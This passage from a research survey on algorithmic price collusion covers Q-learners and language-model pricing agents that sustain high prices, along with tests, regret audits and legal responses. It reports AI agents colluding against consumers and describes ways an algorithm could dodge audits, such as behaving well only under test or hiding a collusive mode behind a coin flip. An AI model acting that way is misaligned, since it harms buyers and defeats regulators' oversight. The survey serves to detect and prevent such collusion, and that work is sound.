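The statistical comparison also ignores the order of prices, so it can't distinguish a regular cycle from the same prices in random order. Its usual form assumes independent observations, but each of these prices depends on the one before. With 40,000 prices in each stream, the standard formula would reject a match if the largest gap between the two distributions were just one percentage point. Two competing designers could fail the test merely because their settings differed slightly from the equilibrium, or because demand in their market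 wasn't quite the same as in the simulation.

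## Trained agents that meet new partners

A firm can train its pricing algorithm in a simulator to avoid losing money on its mistakes in the market, but the algorithm then has to compete with a rival it did not train with. Q-learners usually stop charging the high prices they learned when they are paired with a new partner, even if that partner has the same settings and also learned to charge high prices. High prices return if both sellers keep learning for long enough, and they persist through the change of partner if neither seller's prices depend on the other's. Language models are less tied to one partner, and their prices depend more on their prompts and on which models are paired.

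### Rematching sellers after training

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market, with α = 0.15, β = 0.000004 and 20 available prices. They trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels from 1 to 1.7. Product quality rose with cost, so neither the profit from competing nor the profit from colluding changed between levels, but the prices that produced them did.

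In training, the average profit gain Δ was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost level. The researchers then took one seller from each of two pairs that had trained separately and put them in the same market, starting from random prices. The sellers no longer learned or explored. Otherwise, only the partner and the random draws differed from training, yet Δ fell to about zero over the first 1,000 rounds and stayed there no matter how long the sellers played.

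The collapse was larger than the one Calvano and colleagues saw when they rematched their sellers. Luo and colleagues found that two separately trained sellers can earn less than the competitive profit if they don't adapt.

Low profits don't prove that both rematched sellers charge the competitive price, although Eschenbaum and colleagues describe them as playing the competitive equilibrium. If one seller charged the monopoly price of 1.925 and the other the competitive price of 1.47, their average Δ would be only 0.16, because 78% of customers would buy from the cheaper seller. If both charged 1.70, about the same average price, Δ would be 0.7. Profits may therefore have collapsed partly because the sellers' prices no longer match.

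The researchers also rematched sellers with different costs. Δ was then 72% lower on average than in training. It stayed highest where the costs were far apart, but mainly because the lower-cost seller earned a lot.

### Strategies that fit one partner

A learned strategy sets a price for every combination of last round's prices, but once a pair of sellers has settled, it encounters very few of these combinations. Two pairs can therefore charge the same high price and still respond very differently to other prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues traced where each combination led. One pair returned to its high price from every combination, while another pair with the same high price sometimes got stuck at other prices. When the researchers combined a seller from each pair, the new pair had several possible end points, depending on the starting prices.

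If both sellers are used to the same price and start there, they will stay there, since each strategy repeats it. But with 20 prices per seller there are 400 combinations, so a random start will rarely put both sellers at that price.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pairs of players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one pair, both players have learned to cooperate using win-stay, lose-shift. In the other, one player uses tit-for-tat and the other always cooperates. Both pairs return to mutual cooperation from any state.

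When the win-stay, lose-shift player meets the tit-for-tat player after a round of mutual defection, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates because the last choices matched, and tit-for-tat copies the defection. In the next round, win-stay, lose-shift defects because the choices differed, while tit-for-tat copies the cooperation. Then both defect, and the cycle repeats. With the payoffs of the investment game, each player earns an average of $2.53 a round instead of $3.60. Three of the four starting states lead into this cycle, although both strategies worked perfectly with their original partners.

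Learning can repair the mismatch. In Luo and colleagues' simulation, the win-stay, lose-shift player kept learning against a tit-for-tat player that did not change. The learner ended up always cooperating, which is a good reply to tit-for-tat.

### When learning resumes

Eschenbaum and colleagues also let their rematched sellers keep updating their estimates, still without random exploration. Profits were above the competitive level almost at once, and the sellers eventually regained most of the collusion they had lost. Among sellers with different costs, final profit gains were between about 0.65 and 0.88.

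The recovery is slow, though. Luo and colleagues say it took roughly 40,000 rounds in earlier experiments, which would take 14 months if sellers changed prices every 15 minutes. They therefore asked how much sellers could recover in 10,000 rounds, or about three and a half months.

They trained 500 pairs and sorted the 1,000 resulting policies by how well each did with its training partner and against a best-response partner, one that earns as much as possible against that policy. Robust policies did well with both partners, while exploitable policies did well with their training partner but badly against a best-response partner. When firms then chose among types of policy, no seller met the partner it had trained with.

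With equal costs, in the equilibrium where profits rose about 70% of the way to the monopoly level, both firms chose exploitable policies and a learning rate of 0.5, twice the highest rate in Calvano and colleagues' grid. Fast learning helps a seller with an exploitable policy because it can soon stop charging a high price that its new rival undercuts. Robust policies did better with low learning rates, which preserve what the seller learned in training. When sellers stayed with their training partner, their profits could rise more than 80% of the way to the monopoly level with little or no further learning.

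The starting estimates mattered too. Luo and colleagues rescaled each seller's table without changing the order of its prices, so the seller began with the same policy but higher or lower estimates. When firms could choose between higher and lower estimates, they settled on robust policies with lower ones, and collusion declined. High estimates make a seller abandon its original policy sooner, as in the escape from mutual defection.

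Collusion was also weaker after 3,000 rounds than after 10,000. It did not last when the firms had unequal costs, because the low-cost firm mostly chose a competitive policy and hardly changed it. Eschenbaum and colleagues' sellers did return to collusion with unequal costs, but they had no time limit and had both already learned to collude. A low-cost firm that can choose its policy may have no reason to start with a collusive one.

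### Sellers that do not react to their partner

Eschenbaum and colleagues let sellers see only their own last price, to keep them from adapting too closely to one rival. At the higher cost levels, these sellers still earned high profits in training, and their profits were almost the same with a new partner.

Once learning stops, such a seller bases its next price only on its own last price, so its prices follow the same path whatever a new partner does.

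For the same reason, it can't punish a price cut, so its high prices are not collusion in the strict sense. A rival that kept learning could undercut it without any response. When both sellers kept updating their estimates, they earned less than with fixed strategies, which is consistent with them discovering profitable price cuts.

Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that firms could make collusion last by coordinating the design of their algorithms, including what the algorithms observe. Their results support this only for part of the cost range and only for firms that stop learning. Restricting what the algorithms observe in the same way made Deng and colleagues' Q-learners compete.

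### Telling a language model to be patient

A language model that sets prices normally keeps the same weights throughout. Before each decision, it receives a prompt with instructions and a record of earlier rounds, and its prices change as the record changes. The designer chooses the model, the stated objective and the contents of the record, rather than a learning rate or exploration schedule.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the stated objective in Calvano and colleagues' market. Their main sellers used an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and saw up to 100 past rounds. The prompt told patient sellers to use a discount factor δ of 0.95 and short-sighted sellers 0. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

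Two patient sellers met this condition after 195 rounds on average. The table shows the average price for this pair and others, along with results for a second model, GPT-5-mini. The Δ in brackets is what two sellers would earn if both charged that price.

| Pair | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (0.91) | 2.31 (0.14) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 (0.49) | 2.00 (0.96) |
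| Both patient, but only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 (0.36) | 2.09 (0.83) |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 (0) | 1.05 (−1.75) |

Differences between the sellers clearly weakened collusion in the DeepSeek pairs. In the GPT-5-mini pairs, they also lowered prices but raised profits. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged so far above the monopoly price of about 1.92 that they lost most of the gain from colluding, while the mixed pair earned nearly the monopoly profit. The mixed GPT-5-mini pair also charged more than two patient DeepSeek sellers, so the choice of model mattered more than whether both sellers were patient. These results come from ten runs per DeepSeek pair and five per GPT-5-mini pair.

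Replacing one of the sellers with a smaller DeepSeek model, with 14 billion parameters, made little difference to the average price, which was still 1.78, although the pair took 458 rounds to settle.

Adding sellers seems to matter less than Keppo and colleagues suggest. They report that four patient sellers charged 1.63, or 11% above the competitive price, but they use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. The competitive price for four sellers is 1.33, so 1.63 is 23% above it, about the same margin as with two sellers.

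#### A Q-learner as the partner

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient DeepSeek seller with a Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner. No pair settled within 1,000 rounds, whether or not the Q-learner kept learning. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner was fixed and 1.58 when it kept learning. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the two algorithms, because a Q-learner can't interpret the prices that the language model sets to signal cooperation.

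The experiment can't separate that explanation from the effect of meeting any new partner. Fixed Q-learners also stop colluding when they meet other Q-learners, and those that resume learning need far more than 1,000 rounds to recover. A comparison with two rematched Q-learners would have helped separate the two.

The Q-learner may also have been poorly trained. Keppo and colleagues report an exploration decay β of 0.004, 200 times the highest value in Calvano and colleagues' grid. At that rate, a seller makes only about 250 random choices before exploration ends, far too few to try every entry in its table.

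### What the record contains

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, varied the record of past play that sellers saw. In the baseline, sellers saw a list of past rounds that included the rival's prices, and they charged roughly the monopoly price. The researchers measured prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly).

Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved this index, as did replacing the list with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and it fell to 0.13 when the sellers also chose a probability for each price and revised these probabilities only every 50 rounds. Shortening the list had no such effect, so what the sellers could see in the record mattered more than how far back it went. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely between them.

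The effect of hiding prices also depends on the partner. In a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that saw everything with one that couldn't see its rival's prices. The better-informed seller often charged close to the maximum of 0.36. The other kept making sales at high prices, so it gradually raised its price. Their prices then cycled, and the market price averaged 0.26, about twice the top of the competitive range. The less informed seller earned 71% of the profit in the final 100 rounds. This was a single run, but it shows a seller can follow a high-priced rival using only its own sales figures.

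### Different models in one market

Sellers in a real market may use models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether behavior seen among copies of one model carries over to such mixed markets. The study used four sellers and the cheapest models from four providers, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The models had no earlier experience with one another. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

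| Sellers | Average Δ | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average Δ was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini seemed to affect the outcome most. It always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and lowered its price over about the first 30 rounds. After that, both Gemini and Claude largely stopped reacting, so the market tended to stay at whatever price it had reached.

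The evidence for any particular pair of models is weak. None of the differences between a two-model market and its single-model counterparts remained significant in the main test after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

The effect on stability is much clearer. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them. The GPT sellers kept moving a little toward their rivals' prices, and the rivals responded to each move.

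Four GPT-5-nano sellers had a low Δ because they charged too much, with an average price of 2.62, which is above the monopoly price. Luo and colleagues found that the same model usually went straight to the competitive price. But their sellers had only four prices to choose from, and the highest was the monopoly price, so the upward drift that Lee observed could not have happened there.

The sellers that keep prices high may not profit most. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. This small difference gave the DeepSeek sellers a Δ of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. When a rival undercut a Gemini seller after the first 30 rounds, the Gemini seller lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time.

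### When memory carries collusion to a new partner

A Q-learner's experience with one partner tends to work against it when it meets another, but for language models, earlier experience can help collusion continue. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that collusion between language-model agents can outlast the incentive that produced it and form again after a new agent replaces one of them, but that wiping both agents' memories ends it.

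Luo and colleagues show how much the contents of that memory can matter. They gave GPT-5-mini sellers different records of earlier play and let them compete for 50 rounds. Without a record or any strategic advice, the model charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices.

Two other versions came close to full collusion, both with copies of themselves and with each other. One had a record of play against a robust Q-learner, and the other had a record of play against tit-for-tat and advice to predict its partner's strategy and find the best reply. With some partners, the second version kept trying high prices after long spells of competition and gradually brought both sellers back to charging them.

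## What tests before deployment can certify

Certifying an algorithm means making a justified claim, before deployment, that it will stay within stated limits, such as keeping a seller's prices within 5% of the competitive level. A developer can support this claim with simulations or with a calculation from the known settings. A regulator can also let the algorithm into the market on condition that it passes an audit of the prices it charges there.

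### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs N independent simulations and none ends in collusion. If the true rate of collusion is p, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

After 300 runs without collusion, the algorithm might still collude in up to 1% of runs. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. Many experiments on learning agents use far fewer. After ten clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 26%, and after five, 45%.

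The developer also has to report every run. An algorithm that colludes in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 300 runs without collusion. A developer who repeats the whole test 20 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one pass to report.

The bound holds only for the settings, partners and length of run in the test. Suppose the widget merchant Alice uses an algorithm that starts at $5 and then copies Bob's last price. If the simulated Bob always charges $5, every run passes, whether there are 300 or 3 million. If Bob always charged $6 instead, Alice would also charge $6 from the second round on.

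The length of a test run also matters. Goll and colleagues' pair of learners looked stable after a million rounds but changed their behavior after two million. A longer run is not a substitute for several separate runs, because each round depends on the ones before it.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

Carissimo and colleagues simulated a designers' game with a million ordered pairs of settings. With a third seller, there would be a billion triples. Each run took about ten seconds, so running every pair 40 times would have taken nearly 13 years on a single processor. Parallel computing cut that to a week. Running every triple 40 times would take 12,700 years on a single processor, or 19 years with the same parallel computing.

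If the sellers are otherwise identical, it doesn't matter which one has which settings. That halves the number of pairs and cuts the triples to a sixth, a small saving compared with a thousandfold increase. Testing 20 values per setting instead of ten outweighs that saving, since it gives 64 million pairs before halving.

Forty runs are also too few to certify a pair, because a pair that fails 7% of the time could still pass all 40. Ruling out failure rates above 1% takes 300 clean runs for each pair tested separately. A developer who wants 95% confidence in all million pairs at once needs about 1,680 runs of each, since some bad pairs would otherwise pass by luck. Those runs would take more than 500 years on a single processor.

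Random sampling can put an upper bound on the average rate of collusion, but it can't rule out collusion in particular settings. If a developer draws 300 pairs of settings at random and every run is clean, the average rate across the million pairs is at most about 1%, and the bound would be the same for a larger grid. Collusion could still be certain in 10,000 of those pairs. Firms don't draw their settings at random. They choose the most profitable ones, copy successful rivals or buy from the same supplier, and any of these habits could lead them to the pairs that collude.

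### Why averages are poor evidence

Suppose 70 of 100 runs end at the competitive price and 30 at the monopoly price. The average profit gain Δ is then 0.3, the same as if every pair had settled at 0.3. A rule allowing an average of up to 0.4 would pass this algorithm, even though it charges monopoly prices in 30% of markets. Such a split is realistic, since Siegieda's 1,000 runs with identical settings ended in several distinct patterns.

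Averages over time can also mislead if the simulation stops while pairs of agents are still switching between strategies that each last a long time. Meylahn and Schäfer found pairs doing this at high discount factors.

Counting the runs that break the limit avoids the first problem and requires only a small correction to the bound. One such run in 300 raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%.

Meylahn and Schäfer's proof implies that if the learning rate is low enough, two learners that never stop exploring will keep returning to cooperation wherever win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium. Between sellers, this cooperation is collusion, so a promise that they will never collude would eventually be false. A developer could at most certify a limit on the share of time they spend colluding.

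### Calculating the outcome from known settings

A formula could replace much of this computation. Meylahn and Schäfer's stability boundary can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. It usually predicted whether cooperation or defection would dominate, but only for pairs of Q-learners that learn and explore fast enough for their starting estimates to stop mattering.

The formula has a single exploration rate because both learners in the simulations used the same one. If the rates differ, each learner's gap between estimates depends on its partner's rate, according to the calculation behind the formula. This is because a Q-learner values a new state by the best action available there, so its long-run estimates are affected by its partner's random moves but not by its own.

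Take the game used earlier to illustrate the formula, with T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0 and δ = 0.65. Let Alice explore at a rate of 0.05 and Bob at 0.2:

| | Smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift | Smallest gap under always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's estimates | 0.086 | 0.110 |
| Bob's estimates | 0.209 | 0.103 |

Either player can break an equilibrium, so the prediction uses the smaller gap in each column. Those gaps are 0.086 for cooperation and 0.103 for defection, so the predicted outcome is mostly defection. If Bob also explored at 0.05, the smaller gaps would be 0.209 and 0.103, and the predicted outcome would be mostly cooperation. Alice's algorithm is the same in both cases, so nobody could certify it from her settings alone.

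For some settings, the prediction is the same for every such partner. If Alice's δ is 0.4, her gap under cooperation is at most 0.08, while neither player's gap under defection can fall below 0.1. The rule then predicts mostly defection, whatever Bob's discount factor and exploration rate. In a pricing game, defection means competition. Meylahn and Schäfer tested only equal settings, so this extension to unequal settings would need its own simulations. It also assumes that Bob uses a Q-learner and that the developer knows the payoffs well.

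Deterministic models also require both learning rates and both sets of starting estimates. They are most useful for agents that learn from large batches of experience, where little randomness remains.

Even when a calculation can't certify anything, a developer can use it to decide where to simulate. Simulations are most informative near the predicted boundary.

### Auditing prices by regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) doubt that testing pricing algorithms before deployment can work. Real markets will produce situations that a simulation left out, and a firm could design its software to behave well only under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. Reading the source code requires expensive experts, puts trade secrets at risk and explains little about a neural network. The paper proposes that sellers log data while their algorithms are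 in use and that a regulator check the data for regret.

Regret is the extra profit a seller could have earned by pricing differently while its rivals' prices stayed as they were. The audit uses a version called calibrated regret. For a record of T rounds, in which the seller charged the price p_t in round t and u_t(p) is the profit a price p would have brought in that round, it is

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)],

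where σ is any rule of the form "whenever you charged this price, charge that one instead."

If Alice and Bob both charge $6, Alice earns $200 a round and would have earned $300 at $5, so her regret is $100. If both charge $5, she earns $150 and would have earned nothing at $6, so her regret is zero.

A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price, but it can miss collusion when a seller knows something about demand. Suppose that on half of all days customers will pay at most $3, and that Alice can tell which days these are. She charges $3 on those days and earns $100. On the other days, she and Bob both charge $6 and she earns $200. Her average is $150 a day, and the best single price, $5, would have earned her the same. Calibrated regret also counts what she could have gained by changing her price only on the $6 days. Charging $5 on those days would have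 earned her $100 more, so her regret averaged over all days is $50 a day.

Hartline and colleagues count a seller as plausibly non-collusive if its regret shrinks toward zero as it plays more rounds. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do. If all sellers meet it, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices with another.

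The definition also avoids the dispute over whether Q-learners really punish price cuts. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller at the common price of 1.78 could have earned 0.032 more a round by undercutting. Its regret is 0.032 whether it fears punishment or has misjudged the lower price. Courts have struggled with the same question. Hartline and colleagues quote Judge Stephen Breyer, who doubted in 1988 that a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. The regret standard requires a firm to respond well to the prices its rivals actually charge, and an auditor can measure whether it does.

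### How much data the audit needs

An auditor can see how much a seller sold at the price it charged, but has to estimate how much it would have sold at other prices. To make this possible, the seller logs the probability that its algorithm gave each price. If the algorithm charges $5 with a probability of one in ten, the auditor multiplies sales in the $5 rounds by ten, counts zero for the other rounds, and averages over all rounds. This estimate is accurate over many rounds, but very noisy when the algorithm rarely chooses the price.

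Hartline and colleagues give the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict. With k prices, a highest price of 1, a minimum probability π for each price and 95% confidence, telling a regret below r from one above 2r takes

T = ln(2k²/0.05) × 2(k/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

With only two prices, each charged at least 10% of the time, and r = 0.05, this comes to about 2 million rounds. A seller that changed its price every minute would need almost four years to play them. With 15 prices, each charged at least 1% of the time, it comes to 17 billion rounds.

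The original audit required sellers to charge every possible price now and then. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, dropped this requirement by having the auditor assume that a seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the nearest lower price it did try. This worst-case assumption can overstate the regret of sellers that don't experiment. If Alice and Bob always charge $5, the auditor assumes that Alice would still have sold 50 widgets at $6, for a profit of $200 instead of $150. The auditor therefore assigns her a regret of $50, although her true regret is zero.

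Sellers can pass an audit more easily by adding random prices, but this may change the behavior being audited. Giving each of 15 prices a probability of at least 1% makes 15% of choices random. Hartline and colleagues prove that algorithms with vanishing regret lose little from this randomness. Q-learners have no such guarantee, and in the prisoner's dilemma a change in randomness of this size can move a pair from mostly cooperating to mostly defecting.

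### What the audit can miss

A regulator rarely knows a seller's costs, so the audit clears a seller if its regret is low at any plausible cost. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The most profitable competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but the pair usually charged 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the threshold were 0.006, this seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible.

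This comparison leaves out the error margin that the full audit adds to the estimate. The sellers chose at random in only 1% of rounds, and those choices were spread over 19 prices. After a million rounds, the margin given by the formula is about 150, in a market where no price is above 0.95. The full audit would therefore fail these sellers at any assumed cost, and it would also fail a perfectly competitive seller that explored as little. So a failure may mean collusion, poor pricing or too little data.

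A seller can pass an audit even if its algorithm could have colluded. For example, it could flip a coin to decide whether to run a collusive or a competitive algorithm, and the record would show only the one it ran. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit of such records can reliably estimate the regret of the algorithm itself. The audit covers only one seller's conduct over one period, so it can't replace certification before deployment.

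The audit also has to cover every seller, because one seller can lead a low-regret rival into charging high prices, and the audit can then detect the scheme only from the leader's own regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends requiring all pricing algorithms in a market to have low calibrated regret, which it calls swap regret, partly because regulators can check this without seeing source code.

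### Training sellers not to retaliate

A developer could also change how an algorithm learns so that it colludes less. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, add two things to ordinary Q-learning.

The first is a penalty for treating a rival differently after a price cut. The algorithm looks back over 500 rounds and compares the prices it charged after the rival's low prices with those it charged after the rival's high ones. The difference runs from 0, if the two sets of prices have the same distribution, to 1, if they have no price in common. The algorithm multiplies this difference by a penalty strength λ and subtracts the result from its reward. If a seller with two prices chose the high one 90% of the time after the rival's high price and 20% of the time after its low one, the difference would be 0.7. At λ = 0.2, the penalty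 would equal 14% of the monopoly profit every round.

The second is made-up experience. Every 100 rounds, each algorithm learns from five invented rounds in which it undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't respond.

Sivachandran and Paleja tested the method in Calvano and colleagues' market, with 20 runs per version. Ordinary Q-learners averaged a Δ of 0.88. With both additions, Δ fell to 0.003 at a penalty strength of λ = 0.2 and to 0.002 at λ = 0.5, but λ = 0.05 had almost no effect. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone removed only part of the collusion, and the invented rounds alone removed hardly any. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring Δ close to zero. The method also worked in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion between deep Q-networks.

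When the researchers trained sellers with the penalty alone, the rival no longer reacted to a forced price cut.

These results are stronger than the theory behind them. Sivachandran and Paleja offer a proof that, with two players and a large enough λ, no equilibrium that relies on punishment can survive training. The proof requires λ to be at least the range of possible rewards, about 1 on their scale in this market, so it doesn't cover the values they tested. It also assumes that a Q-learner settles only on the policy with the highest penalized reward. But the penalty is the same for every action in a given round, so it doesn't change which action the learner rates highest, as one step of the proof shows. A colluding pair could apparently keep colluding despite the penalty. The made-up rounds, for which the researchers claim no proof, may therefore be essential to the results.

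Twenty runs without a failure, all with one pair of settings, don't rule out a failure rate of 14%. The method also doesn't target high prices that arise without punishment, such as those set by sellers with no memory. The penalty discourages any reaction to a rival's low price, so it could make a seller slower to match a price cut that reflects lower costs.

A firm has little reason to adopt the method voluntarily, since it lowers profits when every seller uses it. Sivachandran and Paleja didn't test competition between a seller that used it and one that didn't.

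### What the law requires

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms to charge high prices. When the US Department of Justice sued the rental software company RealPage in 2024, it argued that landlords were using the software to share confidential information and align their rents. The department did not need to show how any algorithm had learned. EU and UK law also forbid "concerted practices" that fall short of an agreement, but each firm may still adapt independently to its rivals' prices.

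These basic prohibitions do not require a firm to publish its learning rate or exploration schedule, or to test its algorithm with others before using it. An investigating authority can usually demand such records. The EU's AI Act will require documentation of design choices and testing for high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary retail pricing.

US law offers two ways to go further. A per se rule bans a practice outright, whatever its effects in a particular case. Hartline and colleagues count San Francisco's 2024 ban on automated rent-setting as a per se rule, and say a requirement to pass their audit could be another. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs the purpose and effects of a practice in its market. The researchers suggest using this approach to decide which costs are plausible for a seller, since their simulated Q-learner could escape the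 audit depending on which costs are accepted. The law could also require software suppliers to log the costs that sellers enter.

Research on AI risk has had a similar gap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that other surveys have dealt mainly with individual systems. It treats miscoordination, conflict and collusion between systems as separate kinds of failure and gives the German petrol market as an example of collusion.

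### Freezing an algorithm or letting it adapt

A pricing algorithm is much easier to examine once the firm stops it from learning. A frozen seller in Calvano and colleagues' market has one price for each of 225 states, so an auditor can ask for all of them. When both sellers are frozen, each state determines the next, so the auditor can trace where the sellers end up from any starting point without repeated runs.

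Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, look for signs of collusion in these paths without using the prices. In a version with three prices and nine states, a typical collusive pair goes from almost any other state to a round of low prices and then back to its high price, so one punishment state lies on the return path of all eight states outside the collusive outcome. A competitive pair can go straight to its usual price from any state.

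They tested this idea on 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learners. Three measures of the paths' shape correlated with the profit gain at between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value, so each accounts for between a third and just under half of the variation in profits. That could help an authority decide whom to investigate, but it is too weak to establish whether a particular pair is colluding. The measures also miss grim trigger, where sellers never return to the high price after a cut. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive contained a collusive price sustained by grim trigger.

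Freezing one seller's algorithm does not guarantee low prices if its rival can still learn. If Alice's frozen algorithm copies Bob's last price, a patient Bob does best by charging $6 every round. An auditor could detect this before deployment by calculating the highest average price that any rival could sustain against the frozen algorithm. With 225 states, this is a small computation. If that price is low, the auditor could certify the algorithm for use against any rival, as long as costs and demand stay the same.

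That last condition is the main argument for letting algorithms adapt. A frozen price can become too high or too low as costs and demand change, which would harm customers as well as the firm. But if an algorithm keeps learning, earlier test results may no longer hold. Eschenbaum and colleagues' rematched sellers returned to collusion after they resumed learning.

Freezing is also harder to define for language models, because the prices they set still change with the record of past rounds in the prompt. There are too many possible records for an auditor to test them all.

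A firm could compromise by keeping each version fixed while it is in use and testing every update before release. The regret audit could run alongside these tests, since it measures the seller's whole record regardless of which version set each price. The tests would be informative only if they included the algorithms that rivals use. Competitors that exchanged their algorithms or settings for this purpose could be accused of coordinating them, so an independent auditor would have to hold the algorithms and run the tests.
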